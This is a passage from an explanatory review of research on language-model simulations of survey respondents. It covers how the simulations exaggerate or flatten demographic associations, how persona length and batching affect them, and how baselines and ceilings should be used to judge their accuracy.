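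A typical association was off by much less. The median excess in η² was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model, survey and prompt (excluding the small Llama model's mostly unreadable replies on the World Values Survey). The GSS figures cover only three of the ten questions, because Chen and colleagues treated the answers to the other seven as unordered. They used Cramér's V for all ten. For Sonnet 4.6, V was higher than among real people by a median of 0.15, and the difference was statistically significant for 22 of 40 trait-question pairs.

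Sample size may explain part of the typical excess. Small groups differ by chance, which pushes η² and V upwards. With 100 people in seven groups, η² averages about 6 percent even if the groups are unrelated to the answers. Chen and colleagues calculated the real η² from thousands of people, where this bias is negligible, and the simulated η² from about 100. The bias shrinks as associations get stronger, so it cannot explain the result for banks, where a standard correction would lower the 67 percent only to about 65.

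Chance also makes it hard to interpret how often the models invented differences. Chen and colleagues counted a difference as invented if the highest and lowest groups were at most 10 points apart in reality but at least 25 points apart in the simulation. By this rule, Sonnet 4.6 invented differences for 28 percent of World Values Survey pairs, and two other models did so for up to 41 percent. But if 100 people with evenly split opinions fall into seven equal groups, the highest and lowest groups will differ by about 36 points on average by chance alone. The education gap of 74 points is safer evidence, since its 95 percent interval runs from 60 to 86.

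Pew's digital twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and they made some answers look nearly universal, Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Pew's researchers built each twin from a panel member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then compared the twins with the panel by race, age and party. In the main report, Smith singles out the large errors for Republicans and Black adults. These errors distort every comparison that includes either group, so a party gap can be far too wide even if the simulated Democrats are accurate.

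Simulated partisans also vote almost unanimously. In a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, which *AI-generated survey data* summarizes, 99.96 percent of simulated Democrats and 99.22 percent of simulated Republicans voted for their own party's presidential candidate. Real partisans in the ANES do so less often.

### Associations that are too weak or reversed

The main error in the tests by Wang and colleagues was flattening. They simulated the answers of 1,000 members of Pew's American Trends Panel to 63 questions about economic inequality, and the answers of 1,513 Americans from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) to 27 questions about national identity and citizenship. Each prompt contained eight of the person's answers to other questions, and most versions added a demographic profile of four to 15 traits. They ran 11 models with downloadable weights in both tests, and three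 commercial models (GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5) in the Pew test only.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a regression model on other panel members' real answers to each question. They gave it the same traits and earlier answers as the language models, so its results show how much of a group difference can be recovered from this information. It could not replace a simulation of a new question, because it needs real answers to that question for training.

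The table shows the share of real group differences in the Pew panel that each method reproduced, as judged by the rule in the previous section. The figures for language models are medians across the eleven downloadable models when the prompt included the full profile.

| Real differences between groups | Language models | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| All (1,281) | 42% | 82% |
| In circumstances (474) | 76% | 92% |
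| In attitudes (807) | 22% | 77% |
| In circumstances, 20 points or more | 92% | 99% |
| In attitudes, 20 points or more | 34% | 94% |

The language models did well on questions about circumstances, such as debts, savings and retirement accounts. They did badly on questions about attitudes, such as what the government should provide and what causes inequality, even where the real groups were far apart. The regression had much less trouble with attitudes, so the traits and earlier answers contained information that the language models did not use. Wang and colleagues call the split exploratory, and they based it on the wording of the questions in a single survey, but the 54-point gap between the two types of question is large.

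Most simulated differences were too small. The median ratio of the simulated difference to the real one was 0.21 in both surveys. For example, Black panel members were 20 points less likely than White members to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, although the prompt gave each person's race. The regression put them 17 points apart.

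Part of the shrinkage is normal for any cautious prediction. The regression also predicted differences that were too small, at 0.74 of the real size in the Pew panel and 0.55 in the ISSP. Selecting only differences of at least 5 points adds to the shrinkage, because some reached that size by chance and would be smaller in a new sample. The language models' ratio of 0.21 is far lower than either effect would explain.

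Differences by religion and ethnic origin were flattened the most. In the median model, religious differences kept 0.63 of their real size on questions about circumstances but 0.00 on questions about attitudes. Differences by ethnic origin had a median ratio of 0.01 in the ISSP, where most questions are about attitudes. Income differences in the Pew panel were much better preserved, with a median ratio of 0.71.

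The models also reversed some differences. Roman Catholics in the Pew panel were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility to provide adequate retirement income, but in seven models' simulations atheists were more likely to say so. In the ISSP, Americans of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to call American ancestry important for being truly American, and six models showed the opposite. About one in nine of the clear differences in the simulations were in the wrong direction. The proportion was about a quarter for religion in the Pew panel and almost half for ethnic origin in the ISSP.

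A user who looks only at average error could miss these reversals. Adding the demographic profile to the prompt lowered the average error of group comparisons for seven of the eleven models in the Pew panel, but five of those seven also reversed more differences. Llama 3.1 8B's average error fell by 1.9 points, but it reversed 104 more differences.

The simulated poll by Morris and colleagues provides independent evidence of flattening. Their model pulled Democrats, Republicans and independents towards an even split, and its error for independents was 10.4 points. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 lowered the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the model's bias.

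### Why some studies find exaggeration and others flattening

The four most recent studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Information in the prompt | Comparison | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GSS: seven traits, including party and political views. World Values Survey: five traits, without party or political views | Variance explained by a trait | Exaggeration |
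| Smith (Pew) | Demographic profile and earlier answers | Differences by race, age and party | Exaggeration |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 15 traits, without party or political views, and eight earlier answers | Real differences of 5 points or more | Flattening |
| Morris and colleagues | Census traits with predicted party, ideology and past vote | Percentages within each party | Flattening |

The most dramatic exaggerations are in the associations between political views and banks, political views and gender roles, and party and vote. Wang and colleagues could not have found any of these, because neither of their demographic profiles included party or ideology. Language models may overestimate how much a label such as "conservative" implies because they learn from text, and people who write about politics probably hold more consistent views than the average voter. But political labels do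 not always lead to exaggeration. Morris and colleagues supplied both party and ideology, and the party differences they got were too small.

Savings and debts depend closely on income, age and education, so a model can guess them from a short profile. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why simulated responses preserve group differences in circumstances better than differences in attitudes, which vary widely within every group. Group differences can also disappear on sensitive subjects, because a model may give the same inoffensive answer for every persona. The model used by Sun and colleagues defaulted to "harmless" answers on race, gender, religion and sexuality regardless of the persona, and this was more pronounced for Black and Democratic groups.

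Wang and colleagues examined only real differences of at least 5 points. That threshold suits a test of whether a simulation reproduces known differences, but it excludes cases in which the model turns a very small difference into a large one. For example, it would have excluded the World Values Survey question on which education levels differed by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 in the simulation. Chen and colleagues included weak associations, which a model has more room to exaggerate. The same model could therefore enlarge small differences and shrink large ones, and each study would capture only part of the pattern.

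A simulation can both exaggerate and flatten the same association, depending on the measure. In an invented example, two groups of equal size answer a question on a five-point scale.

| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Standard deviation within each group | Gap | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Simulation | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |

The gap between the groups is a third smaller in the simulation, but group membership explains more than three times as much of the variation because simulated people within each group hardly disagree. The same data would therefore show flattening when measured by gaps and exaggeration when measured by η² or ρ. The choice of measure cannot explain all of the disagreement between Chen and Wang, since Chen and colleagues also found inflated gaps. For Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest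 groups was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey, though small samples also inflate these figures.

The way a researcher obtains the answers can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 60 percent chance that a young person supports cycle lanes and a 40 percent chance that an old person does. Averaging these probabilities gives the right gap of 20 points. If the model instead gives one answer per person and always picks the likelier one, every young person supports the lanes, every old person opposes them, and the gap is 100 points. Wang and colleagues averaged probabilities. Pew collected one answer per twin, and says this can make a common view look nearly unanimous. But Chen and colleagues found excess η² with both methods, so asking for probabilities does not reliably prevent exaggeration.

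Wang and colleagues tested how much the models rely on the demographic labels in the prompt by keeping each person's eight earlier answers but swapping in the profile of a randomly chosen participant. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped the simulated answers by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by people's actual income. Across all differences in the Pew panel, the models reproduced 36 percent when answers were grouped by the labels in the prompt and 12 percent when they were grouped by people's actual traits.

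The differences between simulated groups therefore come mostly from what the model associates with a label, and much less from what the individual has said. This could explain all three errors. The models associate income with owning stocks about as strongly as they should. They associate political views with banks far too strongly and race with the priority of reducing inequality too weakly, and they often get the direction wrong for religion and retirement income. A prompt can also encourage models to rely on labels. Chen and colleagues told their models to predict each answer "based only on this profile", and supplied no earlier answers. But removing the earlier answers did not cause exaggeration in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Their models reproduced about as many Pew differences with the profile alone (40 percent) as with the profile and earlier answers (42 percent).

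Larger models seem to make group differences stronger, which improved the match with human data in one study and worsened it in the other. In each of the five model families that Wang and colleagues ran at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences in the Pew panel. The best of their models, including the commercial ones, reproduced only about 60 percent of those differences. Chen and colleagues found a higher median excess in η² for Sonnet 4.6 than for the smaller Haiku 4.5 on both surveys.

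### Whether noisy human answers explain the exaggeration

Some of the apparent exaggeration could come from the human data. People misread questions, choose between "agree" and "strongly agree" almost at random, or answer according to their mood. This noise weakens every association in a survey. Simulated answers contain much less of it, since repeating a prompt rarely changed the answer in the GSS test by Chen and colleagues. A simulation might therefore show stronger associations than the survey because it is closer to what people really think.

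The size of this effect depends on reliability, the share of the variance in answers that reflects lasting differences between people. The rest is random error. If the error is unrelated to the trait, it leaves the variance between group averages unchanged and adds to the total variance. Writing B for the variance between groups, T for the variance of the true attitudes and E for the variance of the error:

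observed η² = B / (T + E) = (B / T) × (T / (T + E)) = true η² × reliability

For confidence in banks, the observed η² is 1.5 percent. If the true value were the simulated 67 percent, reliability would have to be 0.015 / 0.67, or about 0.02. That would mean 98 percent of the variation in people's answers was random error, and if the same people were asked again a week later, their two answers would correlate at only about 0.02. Even if three quarters of the variation were noise, the true η² would be only 6 percent, and the simulated figure would still be eleven times as large.

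People may also describe their own political views inaccurately. This would weaken the observed association further and add the trait's reliability to the formula as another factor. The product of the two reliabilities would still have to be 0.02. If each were 0.5, the true η² would again be 6 percent.

Noise is also an unlikely explanation for the other large exaggerations. The gender-role question would need a reliability between 0.14 and 0.17 to reconcile a real η² of 10 percent with a simulated one of 60 to 69 percent. To shrink the 74-point education gap in the World Values Survey below 5 points, real people would have to land on the wrong side of the scale by accident about 47 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

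Imperfect reliability could, however, explain smaller exaggerations. If a trait explains 10 percent of the real variation and 15 percent of the simulated variation, a reliability of 0.67 would account for the whole difference. Many of the typical excesses that Chen and colleagues found are about this size, and small-sample bias could also explain some of them.

The same reasoning applies to correlations, except that noise multiplies them by the square root of reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.21 in the survey. A simulated ρ of 0.30 would then look more than 40 percent too strong, even if it were right about people's attitudes. Noise alone could explain a simulation that triples every correlation only if reliability were as low as 0.11. These figures are exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for ρ.

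Whether to allow for noise depends on the simulation's purpose. A pollster who wants to predict a survey's results needs simulated answers as noisy as human ones, so an association that is too strong is an error whatever its cause. Allowing for noise makes sense only for a researcher who wants to estimate the underlying attitudes.

Random error in survey answers also makes flattening look less serious than it is. This error weakens the associations measured in a survey, so a simulation without it should show stronger ones. The simulated differences in the study by Wang and colleagues were far weaker, so they may be even further from the differences in people's underlying attitudes than the ratio of 0.21 suggests. Random error cannot easily produce a reversal either, because it pulls an association towards zero but not past it, and Wang and colleagues counted only real differences whose 95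 percent interval excluded zero.

This assumes that the errors are random. If wealthier people were more reluctant to report their savings, for instance, the survey would understate the link between income and saving, and a simulation that got the link right would appear to exaggerate it. Repeating the question would not reveal the problem, since the same people would probably hold back again. A researcher would need outside evidence, such as bank records, to tell whether the survey or the simulation was wrong.

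## How the information given to the model changes the associations

Many of the simulations in the previous section used short personas with a few traits and sometimes a handful of earlier answers. A short persona can distort demographic associations even if the model gets every group's average right, because the prompt contains little besides demographics that could make two simulated people differ.

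### Why short personas distort associations

Suppose a persona names one of three age groups, one of two sexes and one of three parties. Only 18 prompts are possible, so a researcher who simulates 1,000 people sends each prompt about 56 times. Apart from random variation, simulated people with the same prompt give the same answer. Real people who share a profile often disagree, but the prompt contains no information that would produce that disagreement, so the three traits account for nearly all the variation in the simulated answers.

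The size of the effect depends on how much of the real variation lies between profiles. Call this share k. If the model returns exactly the right average for each profile, the total variance of the answers shrinks to k times its real size, while the covariance between a trait and the answer stays the same. This gives:

simulated correlation = real correlation / √k

If k is 0.10, a real correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.63. If a longer persona let the model predict half of the real variation (k = 0.50), the same correlation would become 0.28. This formula, too, is only approximate for ρ.

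A model usually picks one of the answer options instead of returning an average. If "agree" is the most likely answer in all 18 profiles, every simulated person agrees and the association disappears. Short personas can therefore exaggerate or flatten associations, depending on whether the most likely answer changes from one profile to the next.

Drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities would restore some disagreement among respondents with the same profile. But drawing separately for each question would lose the links between one person's answers. For example, a woman who wants lower taxes than most people with her profile probably also wants less public spending than they do.

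### Seven facts against 175 answers

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared short and long personas for the same people in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*. They drew participants in France, Germany and Spain from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people aged 50 and over. The short persona gave seven facts: country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. The long one added the person's other survey answers, for a total of about 175 facts. Because SHARE's rules keep the data off commercial servers, they ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on their own machines.

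The error in each question's marginal distribution is the total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. The average error across 15 questions fell from 0.422 with seven facts to 0.280 with the longer persona. This is a drop of about a third; the reported 29 percent reduction is the average of the 15 separate percentage changes. The longer persona did better on 12 questions. It did slightly worse on depression and on changes in memory, and about the same on life satisfaction.

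Answers simulated from the short persona, which had only seven facts, also varied much less than real people's. Real people's estimates of their chance of working full-time after 63 clustered near "no chance" and "certain", while the simulated estimates clustered in the middle. The simulated estimates correlated with the real ones at only 0.08, compared with 0.28 for the longer persona. On a question about compound interest, almost every respondent simulated from the short persona answered correctly, but many real people did not.

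These gains are partly due to the extra answers being closely related to the questions tested. Garzón and colleagues removed only the target question from the SHARE personas, so a model predicting someone's general health could still read about their illnesses. It would probably do less well on a subject the other answers didn't cover.

They also tested relationships between variables by repeating a study that had used regression to explain retirement saving among 270 working Americans. They built simulated respondents from the 2004 General Social Survey, and the long persona included an average of 465 earlier answers. The original study had found effects of financial knowledge, attention to the future and tolerance of risk, as well as interactions, meaning that the effect of one factor depended on another. The table gives standardized coefficients, and "n.s." marks those that were not statistically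 significant.

| | Original study | Seven facts | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial knowledge | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the future | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Knowledge × future | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.09 |
| Knowledge × risk | −0.07 (n.s.) | 0.04 (n.s.) | −0.02 (n.s.) |
| Risk × future | 0.13 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.09 |
| All three together | −0.19 | −0.05 (n.s.) | −0.09 |
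| Variance explained | 59% | 81% | 85% |

Only the longer persona produced significant interactions, which Garzón and colleagues count in its favour. But of the three, one had the wrong sign, another was absent among the real people, and the three-way interaction had the right sign at about half the real size. The shorter, seven-fact persona came closer to the real results on all three main effects. Both simulations left too little variation unexplained, so their respondents were more predictable than real people.

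The same test shows how much a very short persona limits variety. When the prompt gave only age, gender and country, the ten most common sets of answers to the six questions about the future covered 88 percent of simulated respondents. They covered 32 percent with seven facts and 9 percent with earlier answers. Respondents of the same age and gender also resembled each other more with seven facts than with earlier answers. For retirement saving, the intraclass correlation (where 0 means no more alike than respondents picked at random) was 0.17 with seven facts and 0.06 with earlier answers. The original participants' individual answers were unavailable, so it is not known which figure is closer to the real one.

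### Interviews and surveys with 1,052 Americans

The experiment in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was larger and used much richer material. An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for two hours each about their lives, work, families and views. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five economic games and five psychology experiments, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The paper first appeared in 2024 under another title, with simulations by GPT-4o. The latest version reports new simulations by Claude Opus 5.5, so its figures differ from those cited in earlier articles.

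Park and colleagues simulated every participant from five kinds of information and left the questions being tested out of the survey answers in the prompt. They also dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had largely asked already. The table covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey. Its third column divides accuracy by people's test-retest consistency, because people gave the same answer only 79.5 percent of the time when asked again. The last two columns give the average strength of the correlation between attitudes and political ideology, and the spread of the simulated answers relative to that of people's answers.

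| Information in the prompt | Same answer as the person | Share of own consistency | Link with ideology | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, party, ideology | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Short self-written description | 59.7% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
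| Real people | 79.5% | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |

With GPT-4o, the simulations' accuracy as a share of people's own consistency was lower, at 0.71 with demographics, 0.82 with survey answers, 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with both. The newer model improved every simulation by a similar amount, so the advantage of richer information stayed about the same. Even with a share of 0.77, the demographic simulation was only about one point more accurate than giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which would have been right 59.3 percent of the time.

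With only demographics in the prompt, the average link between attitudes and ideology was more than twice as strong as among real people (0.57 versus 0.26). Based on the formula above, lost spread seems to explain only part of this. If the model had reproduced the differences between liberals and conservatives accurately but shrunk the spread to 0.70 of its real value, the link would have risen only to about 0.37. The differences themselves must therefore have been about one and a half times their real size. With the interview and survey answers in the prompt, the same calculation gives differences about a quarter too large. These are rough estimates because the spread and the link are averages over somewhat different sets of questions.

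The simulated attitudes were also too closely correlated with one another. The average absolute Spearman correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 among real people, 0.36 when the model was given demographics, and 0.21 when it was given both kinds of rich information. But the demographic simulation gave all 1,052 people the same answer on three questions, including one about happiness, which left 210 pairs with no correlation.

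The simulation based on the short self-written description seems to reproduce the link with ideology well, but its answers were the least accurate and least varied. Park and colleagues attribute its weaker correlations to noise. Its pattern of correlations across pairs of questions matched the real one less closely than the combined simulation's did (0.80 against 0.93).

Any method that predicts a person's most likely answer normally makes correlations somewhat too strong. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model, gradient-boosted decision trees, on other participants' real answers to each question. Correlations between questions were 1.45 times as strong in its predictions as in people's real answers. The ratio was 1.74 for the combined simulation and 2.83 for the demographic one.

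Each simulation was compared with both the real person and the demographic simulation of that person, to test whether the model was answering as an individual or as a demographic type. Simulations from self-written descriptions agreed with the demographic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the person 60 percent of the time. Simulations from the interview and survey answers together agreed with the demographic simulation 69 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time. Simulations from the interview alone or the survey answers alone were still slightly closer to the demographic simulation than to the person.

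Most of the gain in accuracy required much less than a two-hour interview. Removing a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7 percent. The content of the interviews therefore mattered more than the wording. Interviews were better for predicting facts about people's lives, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes. Richer information did not improve predictions in the economic games, where participants could earn real money.

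Michael Bernstein and Jonne Kamphorst worked on both studies, so the two papers are not independent confirmation of each other. Both researchers have since co-founded companies that simulate people, which gives them a commercial interest in the method, although both papers report many results that count against their simulations.

### Differences in accuracy between groups

A simulation that is more accurate for some groups than for others can distort comparisons between them. Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-predicted and worst-predicted group for several traits. The last column shows the same gap in how consistently people repeated their own answers.

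| Trait | Demographics | Interview | Interview and survey | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Giving the model both the interview and the survey answers clearly narrowed the gaps by ideology and education, and narrowed the income gap by about one point. It did not narrow the gaps by race or religious attendance, and the interview alone significantly widened the gap by race. Most of the remaining gaps are about as large as the gaps in how consistently people gave the same answers two weeks apart. People without a high school diploma and people with household incomes under $10,000 were the hardest to predict, and their own answers also changed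 the most over those two weeks. Only about 2 percent of the sample had not finished high school, so the estimate of the education gap depends on very few people.

A simulation that is equally accurate for every demographic group can still get a demographic association wrong. For example, its errors could make rich people too conservative and poor people too liberal.

The psychology experiments test group differences more directly. Park and colleagues checked whether each experiment's effect differed by ideology, party, gender, race, age or education, for a total of 30 comparisons. Real people showed two clear differences, about as many as chance would produce. The demographic simulation showed 12, none of which appeared among real people. The combined simulation also showed 12, only one of which appeared among real people. Richer information reduced the typical difference from 5.5 to 2.1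 times the human size, but barely reduced the number of differences missing from the human data. Some of these may be real but too small to detect in a sample of about 1,000.

### When more information does not help

Other studies found smaller benefits from longer personas. Pew's digital twins had earlier answers as well as demographic profiles, but still exaggerated group differences. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adding earlier answers to a full profile made almost no difference. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* used more than 500 answers per person and, according to Park and colleagues, found that these full personas barely improved on demographics alone.

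The relevance of the information may explain part of the disagreement. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that a person's past answers to the target survey gave the most consistent gains across demographic groups, and recommends using those answers first when they exist. It also suggests that demographics are more useful for matching personas to the population than for writing the personas, since including demographics in the text may produce shallower profiles. Relevance cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues supplied earlier answers from the same survey as their test questions.

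Giving a model more demographic traits can even reduce its agreement with human raters. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five small open models how a person with certain traits would rate a text, and compared the replies with ratings by people who had those traits. The five tasks were rating toxicity, sentiment, politeness and offensiveness, and identifying emotions. For each task, they tried every combination of the available traits, from one trait to the full set.

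Agreement between models and human raters usually peaked when the models were given one to three traits. Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On toxicity, Mistral-7B scored 0.276 without any traits and 0.323 with sexual and gender identity plus political affiliation. No model did best with all eight traits. On politeness, four of the five models did best without any traits, and adding race lowered Llama's score from 0.349 to 0.252. The traits that most influenced human ratings did not reliably help the models.

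The comparison somewhat favors smaller sets of traits over the full set. Eight traits can form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, but only one group of eight. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report the best score at each size, and the highest of 56 noisy scores would tend to beat a single score even if the number of traits made no difference. This cannot explain why no model scored best on toxicity with four traits, since there are 70 groups of four, more than of any other size. Rating someone else's text also differs from stating one's own opinion. The results are therefore a reason to test each added trait in a survey simulation, but they do not show that a short list is always best.

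Removing traits has had mixed effects in another setting. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether simulated people changed their positions as much as real ones. With the model Qwen3-32B, leaving out demographics made the simulation less accurate, but leaving out both demographics and personality traits made it more accurate. With GPT-5 mini, neither change had a consistent effect.

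### Generating several people or answers together

A prompt can also contain information about people other than the one the model is simulating. Some researchers request a batch of respondents in one reply, and applied studies by Jahn and colleagues and by Miklian and colleagues asked for 30 to 50 at a time. Because each piece of text a language model generates depends on everything before it, the first person's answers become part of the information the model uses to produce the second person's.

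Robinson's comparison of one-person and ten-person requests, described earlier, isolated this effect because the personas, example answers, questions and model settings stayed the same. Over three runs, asking for ten people instead of one increased the average error in the correlations by 48 to 58 percent for Qwen and by 114 to 127 percent for Llama. In every run, the error grew for at least 148 of the 171 correlations. Even with one person per request, the correlations averaged about 0.36 in strength, nearly twice the real average, as expected from personas with only ten background traits.

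A further experiment shows that the earlier answers can change the correlations. Robinson gave the models ten identical profiles and completed answers for the first nine people, then had them generate only the tenth person's answers. In one version, the people with a higher body mass index (BMI) also spent more time sitting. The other version paired the same values the other way round, so that people with a higher BMI sat less. Changing only the pairing moved the correlation between BMI and sitting time among the newly generated people from 0.96 to −0.67 for Qwen and from 0.84 to −0.33 for Llama.

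Hiding earlier people's answers from Qwen reduced the correlation error on an American health survey from 0.367 to 0.197 for the tenth person in a batch. It also reduced the error for the second person, who had only one person before them. One person's answers cannot show a correlation, so the distortion can occur without the model picking up a pattern across several people.

Batches usually reproduced the marginal distributions slightly better than separate requests did, so a researcher who checked only those distributions might choose batches, even though their correlations were worse. The evidence is strongest for the European and health surveys. On a third survey, about income and work, too many of the ten-person replies were invalid, and the direction of the effect on Llama varied between runs.

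Putting several questions to the same simulated person raises the opposite problem, because one person's answers should be related. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained models on real survey answers and had them answer each question either separately or after seeing the person's previous answers. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly answers to related questions go together. For European countries outside the training data, a Qwen model's average error in alpha was 0.493 when it answered questions separately and 0.089 when it saw the previous answers. But seeing them also roughly tripled the error in the marginal distributions.

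Huang and colleagues then combined the two approaches. One model estimated how many people would choose each answer, and another wrote complete questionnaires in which each answer depended on the previous ones. They weighted these questionnaires so that the totals matched the first model's estimates, without changing any individual answer. This lowered the error in alpha to 0.028 and kept the marginal distributions as accurate as with separate questions. Asking questions in sequence may not help every simulation, though. Robinson cites a 2026 study by Choi and colleagues in which separate prompts reproduced the relationships between answers better.

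## Baselines, ceilings and what matching correlations leave untested

A simulation that matches people's answers 70 percent of the time could be excellent or almost useless, depending on the ceiling and the floor. The ceiling is usually people's test-retest consistency, and the floor is the score of a simple baseline, such as giving everyone the most common answer. Judging the simulations by Park and colleagues also requires both.

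### Working out a normalised score

The public data set Twin-2K-500 provides data for both a baseline and a ceiling. Its 2,058 participants answered more than 500 questions over four waves, and the last wave repeated 88 of the questions. Toubia and colleagues built digital twins from the earlier answers and compared the twins' accuracy with people's own consistency. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reconstructed this comparison and added a baseline that predicts each answer from the other participants' average answer to the same question. On a scale where 100 means exact agreement, people scored 81.63 against their own earlier answers, the twins 72.65, and the question average 75.56.

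Dividing the twins' score by the ceiling gives 89.0 percent, which sounds like near-complete success. But the question average, which is the same for everyone, reaches 92.6 percent. A normalised score that uses both reference points puts the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1:

(simulation − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (72.65 − 75.56) / (81.63 − 75.56) = −0.48

The negative score means that the twins were less accurate than a method with no information about the individual. With the most common answer as the floor, the same formula gives 0.67 for the simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews and survey answers, and 0.05 for those built from demographics alone. The questions and accuracy measures differ from those used for the twins, so the interviews may not be the only reason the interview-based simulations scored higher.

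Ahn and colleagues found that the question average was more accurate than the simulation in all four data sets they examined. The last column of the table measures how well the simulations distinguished between people, as explained below.

| Data set | Model | Simulation | Question average | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.3% |
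| Megastudy (new studies with people from the same pool) | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.4% |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.8% |

Few studies would have detected this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated answers. Only six compared the simulations with individual people across several questions, and none of the six reported the question average as a baseline.

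Like the regression in the tests by Wang and colleagues, this baseline needs real answers to the question it predicts. A simulation that is less accurate than the baseline may still be useful for estimating the average answer to a new question, but its accuracy score is not evidence that it captures anything about individuals.

A simulation can also score above the ceiling. After subtracting question averages, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between people's two answers to the same question, given about four weeks apart. If the rest is random error, about 61 percent of the variation between people is stable. A simulation that predicted the stable part exactly would correlate with the next answer at √0.61, or about 0.78. This is higher than 0.61 because the person's earlier answer contains random error too. A normalised score of 1 therefore means that the simulation predicts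 an answer as well as the person's own answer from a month earlier does.

### High correlations across questions, poor predictions of individuals

In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 received each participant's full record from earlier surveys. Across 133 questions, the average simulated answer correlated with the average real answer at 0.77. Ahn and colleagues then subtracted each question's real average from both the real and the simulated answers to isolate how each person differs from others. The squared correlation between the real and simulated differences was 4.4 percent, a correlation of about 0.21.

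An invented example with two people and a scale from 0 to 100 shows how both figures can be true.

| Support for | Ana | Ben | Average | Model's answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer library hours | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| A new swimming pool | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Higher parking fees | 25 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

The model's correlation with the real averages is 1. Across the six individual answers, it is still 0.94, because answers vary much more between questions than between people. Yet the model's answers don't show that Ana cares more about the library and Ben more about the pool. To test whether the model captures such differences, a researcher has to calculate the correlation separately for each question or subtract the question averages first.

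The Megastudy twins contained some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's simulated answers to someone else in the same study, the explained variation fell from 4.4 percent to almost zero. Twins built from the full record also explained more variation than those built from demographics alone (2.2 percent) or an empty persona (0.1 percent).

Noise in people's answers cannot explain most of what the twins missed. In Twin-2K-500, 39 percent of the variation between people was random. Another 6 percent came from some people giving higher answers than others on nearly everything, and 55 percent came from stable views on particular questions. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency to answer higher or lower, but only a tenth of the question-specific views. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58 percent of those views.

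Results also depend heavily on the topic. On ten questions about support for policies, the question-specific variation that the twins captured made up 13.4% of all variation between people. On 29 other questions it made up only 0.4%, although people's views on these were almost as stable. A twin's success in predicting someone's political opinions is therefore weak evidence that it will predict anything else about that person.

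The personas contained more useful information than the models extracted. Ahn and colleagues trained a regression on the same records, plus other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0 percent of the individual variation in the Megastudy and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500. Part of the regression's lead over the models comes from those extra answers.

Simulated answers can vary about as much as human answers while mostly failing to reproduce how real people differ from one another. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread from 63 to 93 percent of the human level, but the question-specific variation it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

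### Random forests and similar wording

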